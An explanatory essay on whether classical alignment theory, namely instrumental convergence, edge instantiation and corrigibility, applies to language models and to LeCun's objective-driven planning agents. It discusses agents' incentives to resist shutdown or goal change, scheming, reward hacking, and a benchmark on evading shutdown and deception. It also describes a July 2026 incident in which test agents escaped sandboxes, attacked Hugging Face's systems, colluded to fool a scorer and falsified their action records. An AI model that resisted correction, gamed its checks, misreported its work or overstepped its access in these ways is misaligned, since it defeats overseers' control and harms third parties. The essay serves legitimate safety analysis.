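# Does classical utility-maximizer alignment theory apply to objective-driven AI agents?

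## What the classical theory of AI risk assumes

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of its early theory, from roughly 2000 to 2016, concerns an idealized agent that considers its possible actions, predicts their results and takes whichever action best serves a stated objective. A fairly small group of computer scientists and philosophers derived some alarming predictions from this picture, including that such an agent would resist being shut down, and their arguments make up the classical theory.

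Critics later objected that large language models, the text-predicting systems that came to dominate AI, are not agents of this kind. But other researchers propose systems that look much closer to the original picture. The best-known proposal comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. His objective-driven agent picks its actions at run time by searching for those whose predicted results minimize an explicit cost function. Whether the classical arguments apply to such an agent depends on their assumptions about the machine, which classical theorists seldom spelled out.

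### Expected utility and the standard model

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. An action rarely leads to one certain outcome, so the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Suppose a delivery robot loses one unit of utility per minute. The main road always takes 10 minutes. The shortcut takes 5 minutes with probability 0.8 and 40 minutes with probability 0.2, which averages to 12, so the robot takes the main road. Minimizing expected minutes gives the same answer, since a cost is a utility with the sign reversed.

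The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the general approach the standard model of AI: people define the objective, they build a machine whose actions can be expected to achieve it, and the machine does the rest. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the idea from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends, through Daniel Bernoulli's notion of utility in 1738, to the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. His instances include a planner that finds the cheapest sequence of actions to a goal state, a reinforcement learner that maximizes its expected reward, and the cost-minimizing controllers of engineering. An objective-driven agent therefore belongs to the standard model by construction. Russell's complaint is that people can seldom write down an objective completely and correctly once a machine leaves the laboratory,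 and that a more capable machine will pursue the flawed version more effectively. (Some classical authors also held that any sufficiently advanced system would end up maximizing expected utility, a claim that rests on the disputed coherence theorems.)

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals can make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the paper, gave a deliberately harmless example, a robot that only plays chess. A robot that is switched off plays no games, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by its own utility function. More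 hardware and spare copies of itself would mean more or better chess, so it has a reason to seek those too.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this observation into the thesis that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and one that computes the digits of pi have unrelated final goals, but both do better with more computers. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

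An agent with a modest goal may still keep using resources. One that must make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking the count, since each check slightly raises the probability of success. Bostrom noted that it would continue as long as no alternative had higher expected utility. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar example with ten paperclips. Bostrom qualified the claim about resources, noting that agents that cannot easily acquire and convert them may gain too little to justify the effort. He added that rivals complicate the calculation in ways he did not claim to understand fully.

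The same logic gives an agent a reason to protect its goal. In an example from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot resists when someone tries to change its utility function so that it also plays checkers, because it would then play less chess.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that scenarios of this sort project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is different from wanting something. The second point is true, and Bostrom agreed with it. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But the chess robot doesn't need a desire to dominate. If it only wants to play chess, it already has a reason to stop someone from unplugging it.

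A more damaging objection comes from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018). It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead it to strategies outside that space. This seems right for ordinary chess programs, which search over legal moves, because no legal move can stop someone from unplugging the machine. Omohundro's robot differs because he assumed that it models the future effects of actions in the physical world, and his argument depends heavily on that assumption.

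### Edge instantiation

The second argument concerns edge instantiation, the tendency of strong optimization to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme way that its author did not intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among those who proposed the idea. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, a page on a website that explained alignment concepts, illustrates it with the sorcerer's apprentice. You tell an agent to fill a cauldron, expecting four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace, perhaps because its utility function kept rising with the amount of water.

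The natural repair is to cap the score, giving 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. An expected-utility maximizer still gains from raising the probability of a 1 from 99.9% to 99.99%, and it can do so by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. A ban on moving more than 50 kilograms of material also fails if the agent can build helpers that the ban does not cover. Each patch removes one extreme solution, but the new maximum tends to be another extreme solution.

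Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the mechanism in more mathematical terms. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, optimizing it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about. Russell does not claim that this always happens. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether the claim is obvious. According to the post, it is likely to hold when the optimizer drives its target to unusual values, but this is less clear when the target only needs to reach a plausible value. Arbital's page also presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced agents, supported mainly by thought experiments.

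### Corrigibility

If objectives are bound to contain mistakes, people need to be able to fix them afterwards. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition not to resist being corrected, given new goals or shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) also requires that the agent not deceive its programmers, that it tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that it preserve the programmers' control when it builds new systems.

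They studied a simple case of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. For almost any utility function, the agent can score higher by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to keep the button from working. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) gave the example of fetching someone coffee, a goal that already implies avoiding shutdown. The obvious solution is to reward the agent for shutting down on request, but it is hard to choose the size of the reward.

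Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 from working undisturbed and $c$ from shutting down on request, and its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability one half. Leaving the button alone is then worth $5 + c/2$. Disabling it loses the agent 1 unit of utility and guarantees it the other 9, so the agent gains by disabling it whenever $c$ is below 8. If $c$ is above 10, the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, possibly by doing something harmful. The safe range between 8 and 10 shrinks towards the single value 10 as the utility lost by disabling the button falls towards zero.

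A reward of exactly 10 works in this toy case. It stops working once the agent's prospects change: Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that wins the lottery, so that carrying on becomes worth more than shutting down. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent

- shut down when someone presses the button,
- do nothing to prevent the press,
- do nothing to cause it,
- build only successors that obey the button as well, and
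- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

They found no function that meets all five, and each repair they tried failed in some way. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a simpler explanation of the paper, attributes the paper's results to expected-utility maximization alone, not to anything special about shutdown.

### Six conditions

None of these authors had a particular machine to examine. Omohundro spoke in March 2008 to researchers on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like competence, and told them that he did not care whether a system used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Bostrom's article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal, and dealt mainly with a hypothetical superintelligence. His book was for general readers, and according to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* article it ranked seventeenth on the New York Times list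 of best-selling science books in August 2014. Soares and colleagues wrote for an AI and ethics workshop in January 2015, and remarked that autonomous systems at or above human general intelligence "do not yet exist". They were all after arguments that would hold for any design. The price was that they left many properties of the design unstated, and one has to recover these from the arguments. There are six:

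1. The objective is explicit.
2. The objective stays fixed.
3. The agent's model of the world includes the agent, its operators and its off switch.
4. The search is strong.
5. The agent cares about results far enough ahead.
6. No other part of the system steers behavior towards something else.

The three arguments draw on them unequally.

| Condition | Instrumental convergence | Edge instantiation | Difficulty of corrigibility |
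|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit objective | A settled goal is enough | Yes | Yes, as the problem is usually stated |
| 2. Fixed objective | Yes | Only during one search | Yes |
| 3. Model includes agent, operators, off switch | For self-preservation and goal preservation | No | Yes |
| 4. Strong search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Results far ahead | Yes | No | Yes, past the moment of shutdown |
| 6. Nothing else steers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

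Edge instantiation requires the fewest assumptions. Soares and colleagues described a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm had a score to raise and enough search to find something its users had not thought of, but it had no model of those users and no preferences about the future.

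Condition 1 is weaker than it looks for instrumental convergence. Omohundro accepted that designers might leave a system's first goals implicit in its code, but he expected a self-improving system to make them explicit so that later versions would keep serving them. When engineers write the cost function themselves, they meet condition 1 directly.

Condition 2 is both a premise and a prediction. Staying switched on serves an agent's current objective only if the agent will still pursue that objective later. An agent that expects its operators to replace its objective has less reason to stay on and more reason to prevent the replacement. The arguments therefore assume that the agent judges the whole future by its current objective, including futures in which someone has given it a different one. Omohundro and Bostrom both listed exceptions, however. For example, an agent might alter its own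 goals to make a threat or a promise credible, or drop part of a utility function that takes too many resources to store.

The chess-program objection applies to condition 3. Soares and colleagues conceded that programming a simple agent to stop at the press of a button is straightforward, and that corrigibility problems begin only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. Seeking resources requires less of an agent, which can hoard batteries without representing an off switch as long as its model connects batteries to its goal.

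Condition 4 can hold to different degrees. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, and Arbital's page on edge instantiation describes the problem as much less severe in less advanced agents. A weak search may never reach the strange solution, so its good behavior is poor evidence about what a stronger search with the same objective would do.

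Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that "extends some way into the future", which is condition 5. Caring less about later results may not be enough to break this condition. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that discounts the future at a steady rate discounts the future drawbacks of expansion along with the future gains, so expansion can remain worthwhile indefinitely. A hard cutoff is different, because a planner that counts nothing after its tenth step gains nothing from being alive at the eleventh.

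Condition 6 is the easiest to overlook. All three arguments show which actions rank highest under an objective, but the system takes those actions only if its other parts carry them out. A fixed rule that cuts the motors, or a learned habit that takes over before the search finishes, could prevent this, making the system safer or more dangerous. Omohundro doubted that constraints would hold, since a capable system would look for ways around any barrier to its goal. Extra parts can also bring the danger back. Arbital's page considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, so it does not maximize overall. If just one of the routines that propose plans to it optimizes hard for something, even its own use of disk space, the agent may still end up flooding the room.

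## Why critics said the theory does not fit language models

Omohundro's chess robot meets the six conditions because he imagined it that way. A language model gets its behavior from training, and critics argued that nothing in the training supplies the objective from which the theory starts. Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, often through reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a high reward more likely. The critics had objections about both stages. (Rohin Shah and Elliott Thornley attacked the theory from another side, by questioning what the coherence theorems prove.)

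### A predictor with no run-time objective

The argument about pretraining comes from *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus observed that GPT models do not seem to be agents overall, yet a prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways. Janus explained this by what pretraining optimizes, which is conditional inference, or predicting what is likely to come next given the text so far. A model that does this well is a simulator, and the characters in its text are things it simulates. It simulates someone who badly wants to win when it continues a chess champion's memoir, but no one with goals when it continues a dishwasher manual.

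The argument assumes that prediction gives a model no incentive to influence the future. Training compares each prediction with text that already exists, so a model can't improve its score by changing the world. The argument also assumes that the network learned only to predict and did not pick up another goal during training, a qualification Janus makes with the words "insofar as it is inner-aligned". If both assumptions hold, a pretrained model has no utility function over outcomes, and shutting it down doesn't interfere with any plan of its own. It also doesn't meet the condition of having a fixed objective, because the goals in its output change with the prompt.

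But a simulated agent can do real things. If a program runs the model's text as commands, and the text comes from a character determined to stay switched on, it matters little whether the determination belongs to the character or the network. Language models even fit the theory better than chess programs in one respect, because their training text describes operators, off switches and failed tests. The larger limitation is that *Simulators* describes models trained only to predict, and developers usually train them further.

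### Reward as a shaping force

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that textbooks are misleading when they describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward, a description that makes it look like a better match for the theory. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press changes the robot's network so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it just did in similar situations. This strengthens its habits of spotting trash, picking it up and dropping it in the can. The press doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot had none. By the time the robot learns what the button does, it already cares about trash.

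The argument assumes that reward works only by strengthening the computations that produced the rewarded behavior, and that early in training these computations concern the task. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" strictly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find a policy that maximizes reward, but only with very thorough exploration, and Turner pointed out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Selection for high reward also doesn't show that an agent will aim at reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success and did not produce animals that aim at it. Selecting the robot for reward is also just as much selecting it for putting trash away.

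If this is right, a flawed reward function poses a different hazard from a flawed utility function. Edge instantiation arises when an agent searches for whatever scores highest under its stated objective, and the agent Turner describes does not do that. Turner advised alignment researchers to stop worrying about which objectives are safe to maximize and to ask what kind of thinking a training process produces.

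The essay does not reject instrumental convergence, however, and relies on it in one place. The trash robot declines to press its own button because doing so would change its values and lead it to put away less trash. This is Omohundro's argument about goal preservation, applied to a case where the result is harmless. A footnote gives a more worrying version, suggested by Quintin Pope, in which the robot seeks control of the button to stop anyone else from changing its values.

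Its scope is also narrower than its title suggests. A note added in 2023 says that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly and do not plan with a model of the world. Turner also admitted not having analyzed what happens when reinforcement starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is serious because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and scoring, so it may already have thoughts about them that reinforcement could strengthen.

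Defenders of the classical theory have another reply, which holds even if no model ever cares about reward. Training on tasks that take hours rewards a model for staying focused on an outcome, recovering from setbacks and obtaining the access it needs. Reinforcement on thousands of such tasks should strengthen whatever in the model produces this behavior across tasks. The trained model may act much like an agent with a goal, although nobody specified the goal and it is stored somewhere in the network's weights.

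### Counting possible goals

A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because it plans to pursue something else later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, argued that training might well produce one. He reasoned that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. By this reasoning, more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers, so we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

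Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes must compute something fairly specific, while one that memorizes its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are vastly more networks of the memorizing kind, so by the same reasoning we should expect neural networks to fail on new examples, but they usually don't. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Among all functions that fit those examples, the share that gets even half of the other sums right is so small that a high-precision mathematics program rounds it to zero. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can fit the training data and still fail, by deliberately training some that got nearly every training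 example right and did no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training doesn't produce such networks.

Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome as equally likely when training heavily favors some. They also doubt that a trained network has a "goal slot", a separate component whose goal could be replaced without changing the rest of the network. They argue that maintaining general-purpose machinery for pursuing any goal takes a lot of resources, and that training usually finds something more specialized. On their view, saying that a model has a goal is a way of summarizing its habits. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

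Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the essay, accepted that networks generalize but denied that the counting argument predicts they won't. He argued that simple rules can be written in more ways than complicated ones, so a proper count already favors them. He added that once a model can plan and deceive, any goal fits the training data, because a schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal. Byrnes conceded that the argument carries almost no weight if capable scheming is ruled out for other reasons. I find the parody convincing against a bare count of goals, but it barely addresses models that already have the abilities Byrnes assumes.

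One example in the essay closely resembles an objective-driven agent. A hospital system asks a language model for many operation plans, has a trained classifier estimate the odds that each plan leads to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. Belrose and Pope expect that with more candidates, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They expect that it would not hack its own server or blackmail the administration. This is a fair point against scheming, but the plans that fool the classifier are also a good example of edge instantiation.

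### Instrumental reasoning across training stages

If reinforcement learning pushes models back towards goal pursuit, instrumental reasoning should grow as training proceeds. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in training. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimization), and finally learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct.

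The researchers gave 16 copies the same 76 tasks, on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. In one task, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and the researchers counted the answers that scored at least 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the same answers as a second judge.

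| Copy of the model | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
| After preference optimization | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
| Reinforcement, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 78% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

The rate rose, then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first copy and the last, 13 tasks lost their positive mark and 3 gained one. The paper's abstract and results section give slightly different p-values for this drop (0.015 and 0.03 against 0.009 and 0.02), but all are below the usual 0.05 threshold. A larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only its two endpoints.

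The early rise is weaker evidence than the fall. Most of it came with preference optimization, before reinforcement began, and the peak at step 200 comes from a single copy of the model on which the two judges agreed little more often than chance. The fall is evidence against the view that all reinforcement learning encourages power-seeking. But it is weak evidence about long tasks because, as Alparslan and colleagues note, a reward based on checking mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or protect itself. The benchmark also scores what a model writes about a scenario, and a model could learn to write less about such plans without becoming less likely to carry them out.

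### The July 2026 incident

Reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score, is better documented. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a common problem in both training and evaluations. The report followed the largest known case, which occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of the agents escaped their isolation controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

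Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They then worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

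These findings have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They looked mostly at one week in July and did not check OpenAI's own account.

Much of this looks like instrumental convergence. The modest goal of passing a test led agents to gain access, cooperate and hide evidence, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it lay outside their tasks. According to a passage from OpenAI's report quoted in Reece (2026), the agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. The classical theory predicts this behavior from a stronger search. Other details fit the theory less well. Some agents risked their own passing scores by running experiments to benefit the group, which is odd for an agent that maximizes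 its own score.

The incident does not refute Turner either. A reward optimizer would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task and get no reward, but an agent with an impossible task never faces that choice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. That fits Turner's account, which would lead one to look for a habit that reward had strengthened.

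LeCun is not alarmed by the incidents. In the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, in sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted software) that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Others had made similar points in July. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the models had followed the goal they were set in an unexpected way, and the security researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had cheated, not gone rogue.

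LeCun has a good case about the sandboxes. The Next Web reports that an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. It is less clear whether better sandboxes would be enough. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

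LeCun's claim that the agents did as they were told is harder to accept. OpenAI asked them to break into particular test software in a particular way, but they targeted the scorer to get a better score. Even if LeCun is right, an agent that follows its objective faithfully into someone else's servers is the kind the classical theorists worried about, like the agent that floods the workplace because it was told to fill a cauldron.

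### What the theory can regain

Omohundro applied his theory to AI systems regardless of their design, but that approach does not carry over to language models. Nobody can inspect a language model and find its objective, so nobody can work out what would maximize it. Researchers instead have to measure how often a given model behaves as the theory predicts, and the results so far vary with the model, the training stage and the judge assessing the behavior.

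The theory might regain relevance in two senses. The first is that its predictions are coming true. The July incident gives this some support, but a few striking cases do not restore the general argument, and the OLMo-3 results are evidence against it. The second, more modest sense is that its premises fit objective-driven agents. Such an agent has, by design, the run-time objective that Janus found missing from language models. Turner's argument about reward doesn't apply to this objective either, since the planner minimizes the cost whatever role reward played in training the other parts. And there is no need to count possible goals when one can read the cost function.

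An objective-driven design restores the explicit objective and a search that serves it, but not the theory's other conditions. Belrose and Pope's hospital system also has an explicit score and searches over plans, but its classifier doesn't reward plans to take over the hospital. An objective-driven agent could be harmless for a similar reason, or because its world model, like the rules of chess, doesn't include an off switch.

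## How an objective-driven agent chooses an action

An objective-driven agent chooses each action by solving an optimization problem. It considers many possible sequences of actions, uses its world model to predict where each would lead, and scores each prediction against its objective. It then carries out the first part of the best-scoring sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Engineers call this method model predictive control, and *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) traces it to the control theory of the 1950s. The newer development is that the agent learns its world model from data, often video, whereas engineers used to write the equations of motion themselves.

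### One decision, step by step

Zhou, Pan and colleagues, including LeCun, built a simple agent of this kind in *DINO-WM* (2024) and tested it on simulated tasks such as steering a ball through a maze and pushing a T-shaped block into position.

The agent starts with a camera image, $o_0$. A network called an encoder, $\Phi$, turns the image into a long list of numbers, the latent state $z_0 = \Phi(o_0)$. DINO-WM uses the encoder from DINOv2, an existing image network, which divides the image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The user sets the goal by supplying a second image, $o_{\text{goal}}$, of the scene as it should look at the end. The same encoder converts it to $z_{\text{goal}} = \Phi(o_{\text{goal}})$.

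Next, the planner proposes a sequence of $H$ actions, $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}$, where $H$ is the planning horizon. The world model $f$ predicts the latent state after the first action, then uses this prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on:

$$\hat z_0 = z_0, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t) \quad \text{for } t = 0, \dots, H-1$$

The hat marks a prediction. The cost of the sequence is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal:

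$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

To calculate it, subtract one list of numbers from the other, square the differences and add them up. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost:

$$(a_0^*, \dots, a_{H-1}^*) = \arg\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

The agent executes only the first $K$ of these actions, where $K$ is at most $H$, then takes a new picture and plans another $H$ steps from there. Engineers call this a receding horizon, because the end of the plan moves away as the agent approaches it. Replanning helps because small prediction errors add up over a long sequence, and a new picture removes the accumulated error. When Zhou and colleagues let their agent replan instead of executing a whole plan blindly, its success rate rose from 80% to 98% in the maze and from 74% to 96% in a task that required finding a door between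 two rooms. On the T-shaped block the gain was smaller, from 86% to 90%.

The world model learns from recordings of actions and their results. For each recorded step, training adjusts $f$ so that its prediction comes closer to the encoding of the next image. In the maze, the recordings were 2,000 sequences of random movements. A single image can't show how fast something is moving, so DINO-WM's model can also take earlier frames as input, and going from one frame to three raised success on the T-shaped block from 76% to 92%. The training uses no goals or rewards, so the same model can be used with any goal image that a user later supplies. Here, the independence of capability and goals that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis describes is useful to engineers.

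The planner's formula resembles the expected-utility formula, with a whole sequence of actions in place of one. But DINO-WM predicts a single future for each sequence and assigns no probabilities, so its planner can't weigh a likely success against an unlikely disaster. The delivery robot described earlier would take the shortcut if it predicted only the most likely journey. The planner also scores each sequence only by the last predicted state, at step $H$, so what happens on the way or afterward doesn't affect the score.

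Designers can change the last of these. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a cost that also favors intermediate states close to the goal, to help the planner make progress.

### Searching for a cheap plan

The formula says which plan is best but not how to find it. Trying every sequence is hopeless when actions are continuous, so planners use approximate methods. The most common in this literature is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works by repeated sampling:

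1. Draw $N$ action sequences at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the few sequences with the lowest costs.
4. Move the center of the distribution to the average of these, and adjust its spread to match theirs.
5. Draw a new batch from the updated distribution, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until a plan succeeds.

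Each round concentrates the samples around the lowest-cost plans from the previous round. The method needs only the cost of each plan, not an explanation of why some plans cost less.

Gradient-based planning uses that extra knowledge. A neural network is differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a small change in any input would change the output. The planner therefore starts with one sequence, calculates how the cost would respond to a small change in each action, and adjusts every action in the direction that lowers it:

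$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t}$$

Here $\partial C / \partial a_t$ is the slope of the cost with respect to action $a_t$, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The planner repeats the adjustment many times, using one imagined future each time, while CEM uses $N$ per round.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless got much better results from CEM than from gradient-based planning, and Agrawal and colleagues matched CEM with gradients only after further training of the world model. How hard these planners search in practice, and how often they exploit errors in the model, has to be measured. LeCun expects gradients to work well when the cost changes smoothly with the actions. When the cost changes abruptly or the choices are discrete, he suggests other methods, including tree search like that used in chess programs.

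### Pushing a block

Suppose a robot has to push a block on a table from (0, 0) to a goal at (6, 3), measured in centimeters to the right and up. For simplicity, the latent state is just the block's position, and the world model predicts that the block moves exactly as far as the robot pushes it. The horizon is three pushes, and the planner considers three plans.

| Plan | Pushes (right, up) | Predicted end | Cost |
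|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 0² + 3² = 9 |
| B | (2, 1), (2, 1), (1, 1) | (5, 3) | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| C | (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 1) | (3, 5) | 3² + 2² = 13 |

Plan B has the lowest cost. A planner using CEM could keep A and B and center its next batch on their average, which ends at (5.5, 1.5). It could then find better plans nearby. A gradient-based planner could improve B directly. B stops one centimeter short, so the slope of the cost is −2 for the rightward part of each push and 0 for the upward part. With $\eta = 0.1$, one gradient step extends each push 0.2 centimeters to the right, which moves the predicted end to (5.6, 3) and lowers the cost from 1 to 0.16.

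Say the robot takes plan B and executes its first push, (2, 1). The model predicts that the block will be at (2, 1), but the gripper slips and the new picture shows it at (1, 1). The robot now plans three more pushes from where the block really is.

| Plan | Pushes (right, up) | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of B, then wait | (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) | (4, 3) | 2² + 0² = 4 |
| D | (2, 1), (2, 1), (1, 0) | (6, 3) | 0 |
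| E | (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) | (7, 2) | 1² + 1² = 2 |

After one push, the robot drops the rest of plan B and starts plan D, with the same objective. Its world model still doesn't account for slipping, and the robot may well slip again, but it can use each new picture to correct the result.

### LeCun's 2022 design

The loop above is only the core of what LeCun proposed. His 2022 article is a position paper, which reports no working system and says that almost all of its ideas come from earlier work. It describes an agent made of six modules, all of them differentiable so that slopes can pass from one to another:

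- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- **The world model** fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states.
- **The cost module** gives each state a number, which LeCun calls its energy and compares to discomfort. It has two parts, a fixed intrinsic cost and a trainable critic.
- **The actor** proposes action sequences, searches for the cheapest and sends the first actions to the motors.
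- **The short-term memory** stores states and their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The agent calculates the cost of a state $s$ (LeCun's letter for what appears above as $z$) by adding up many smaller costs:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is one term of the intrinsic cost, and each $TC_j$ is one term of the critic. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so it can emphasize different subgoals at different times.

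The intrinsic cost contains the agent's basic drives. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, along with curiosity, a liking for human company and discomfort at human pain. LeCun would therefore hand-code at least one drive, maintaining the robot's energy reserves, that Omohundro expected to arise without being programmed.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, with no learning and no outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The terms are fixed, but the configurator still sets their weights, and the formula allows it to set a weight to zero, which would switch a safety term off. LeCun saw some of this problem. He warned that complex changes to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives, including safety guardrails, hard to control, and preferred to give the configurator more freedom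 over the critic. If taken literally, the rule would also prevent designers from correcting a mistake they discovered in the intrinsic cost.

The critic estimates costs that the agent hasn't incurred yet. It takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time $\delta$ later, and adjusts itself to predict it. In the simplest version, training reduces the error

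$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the stored state. A good critic lets the agent take distant results into account without running the world model all the way to them. The configurator can also use the critic to focus the agent on a subgoal, such as getting a nut onto a screw.

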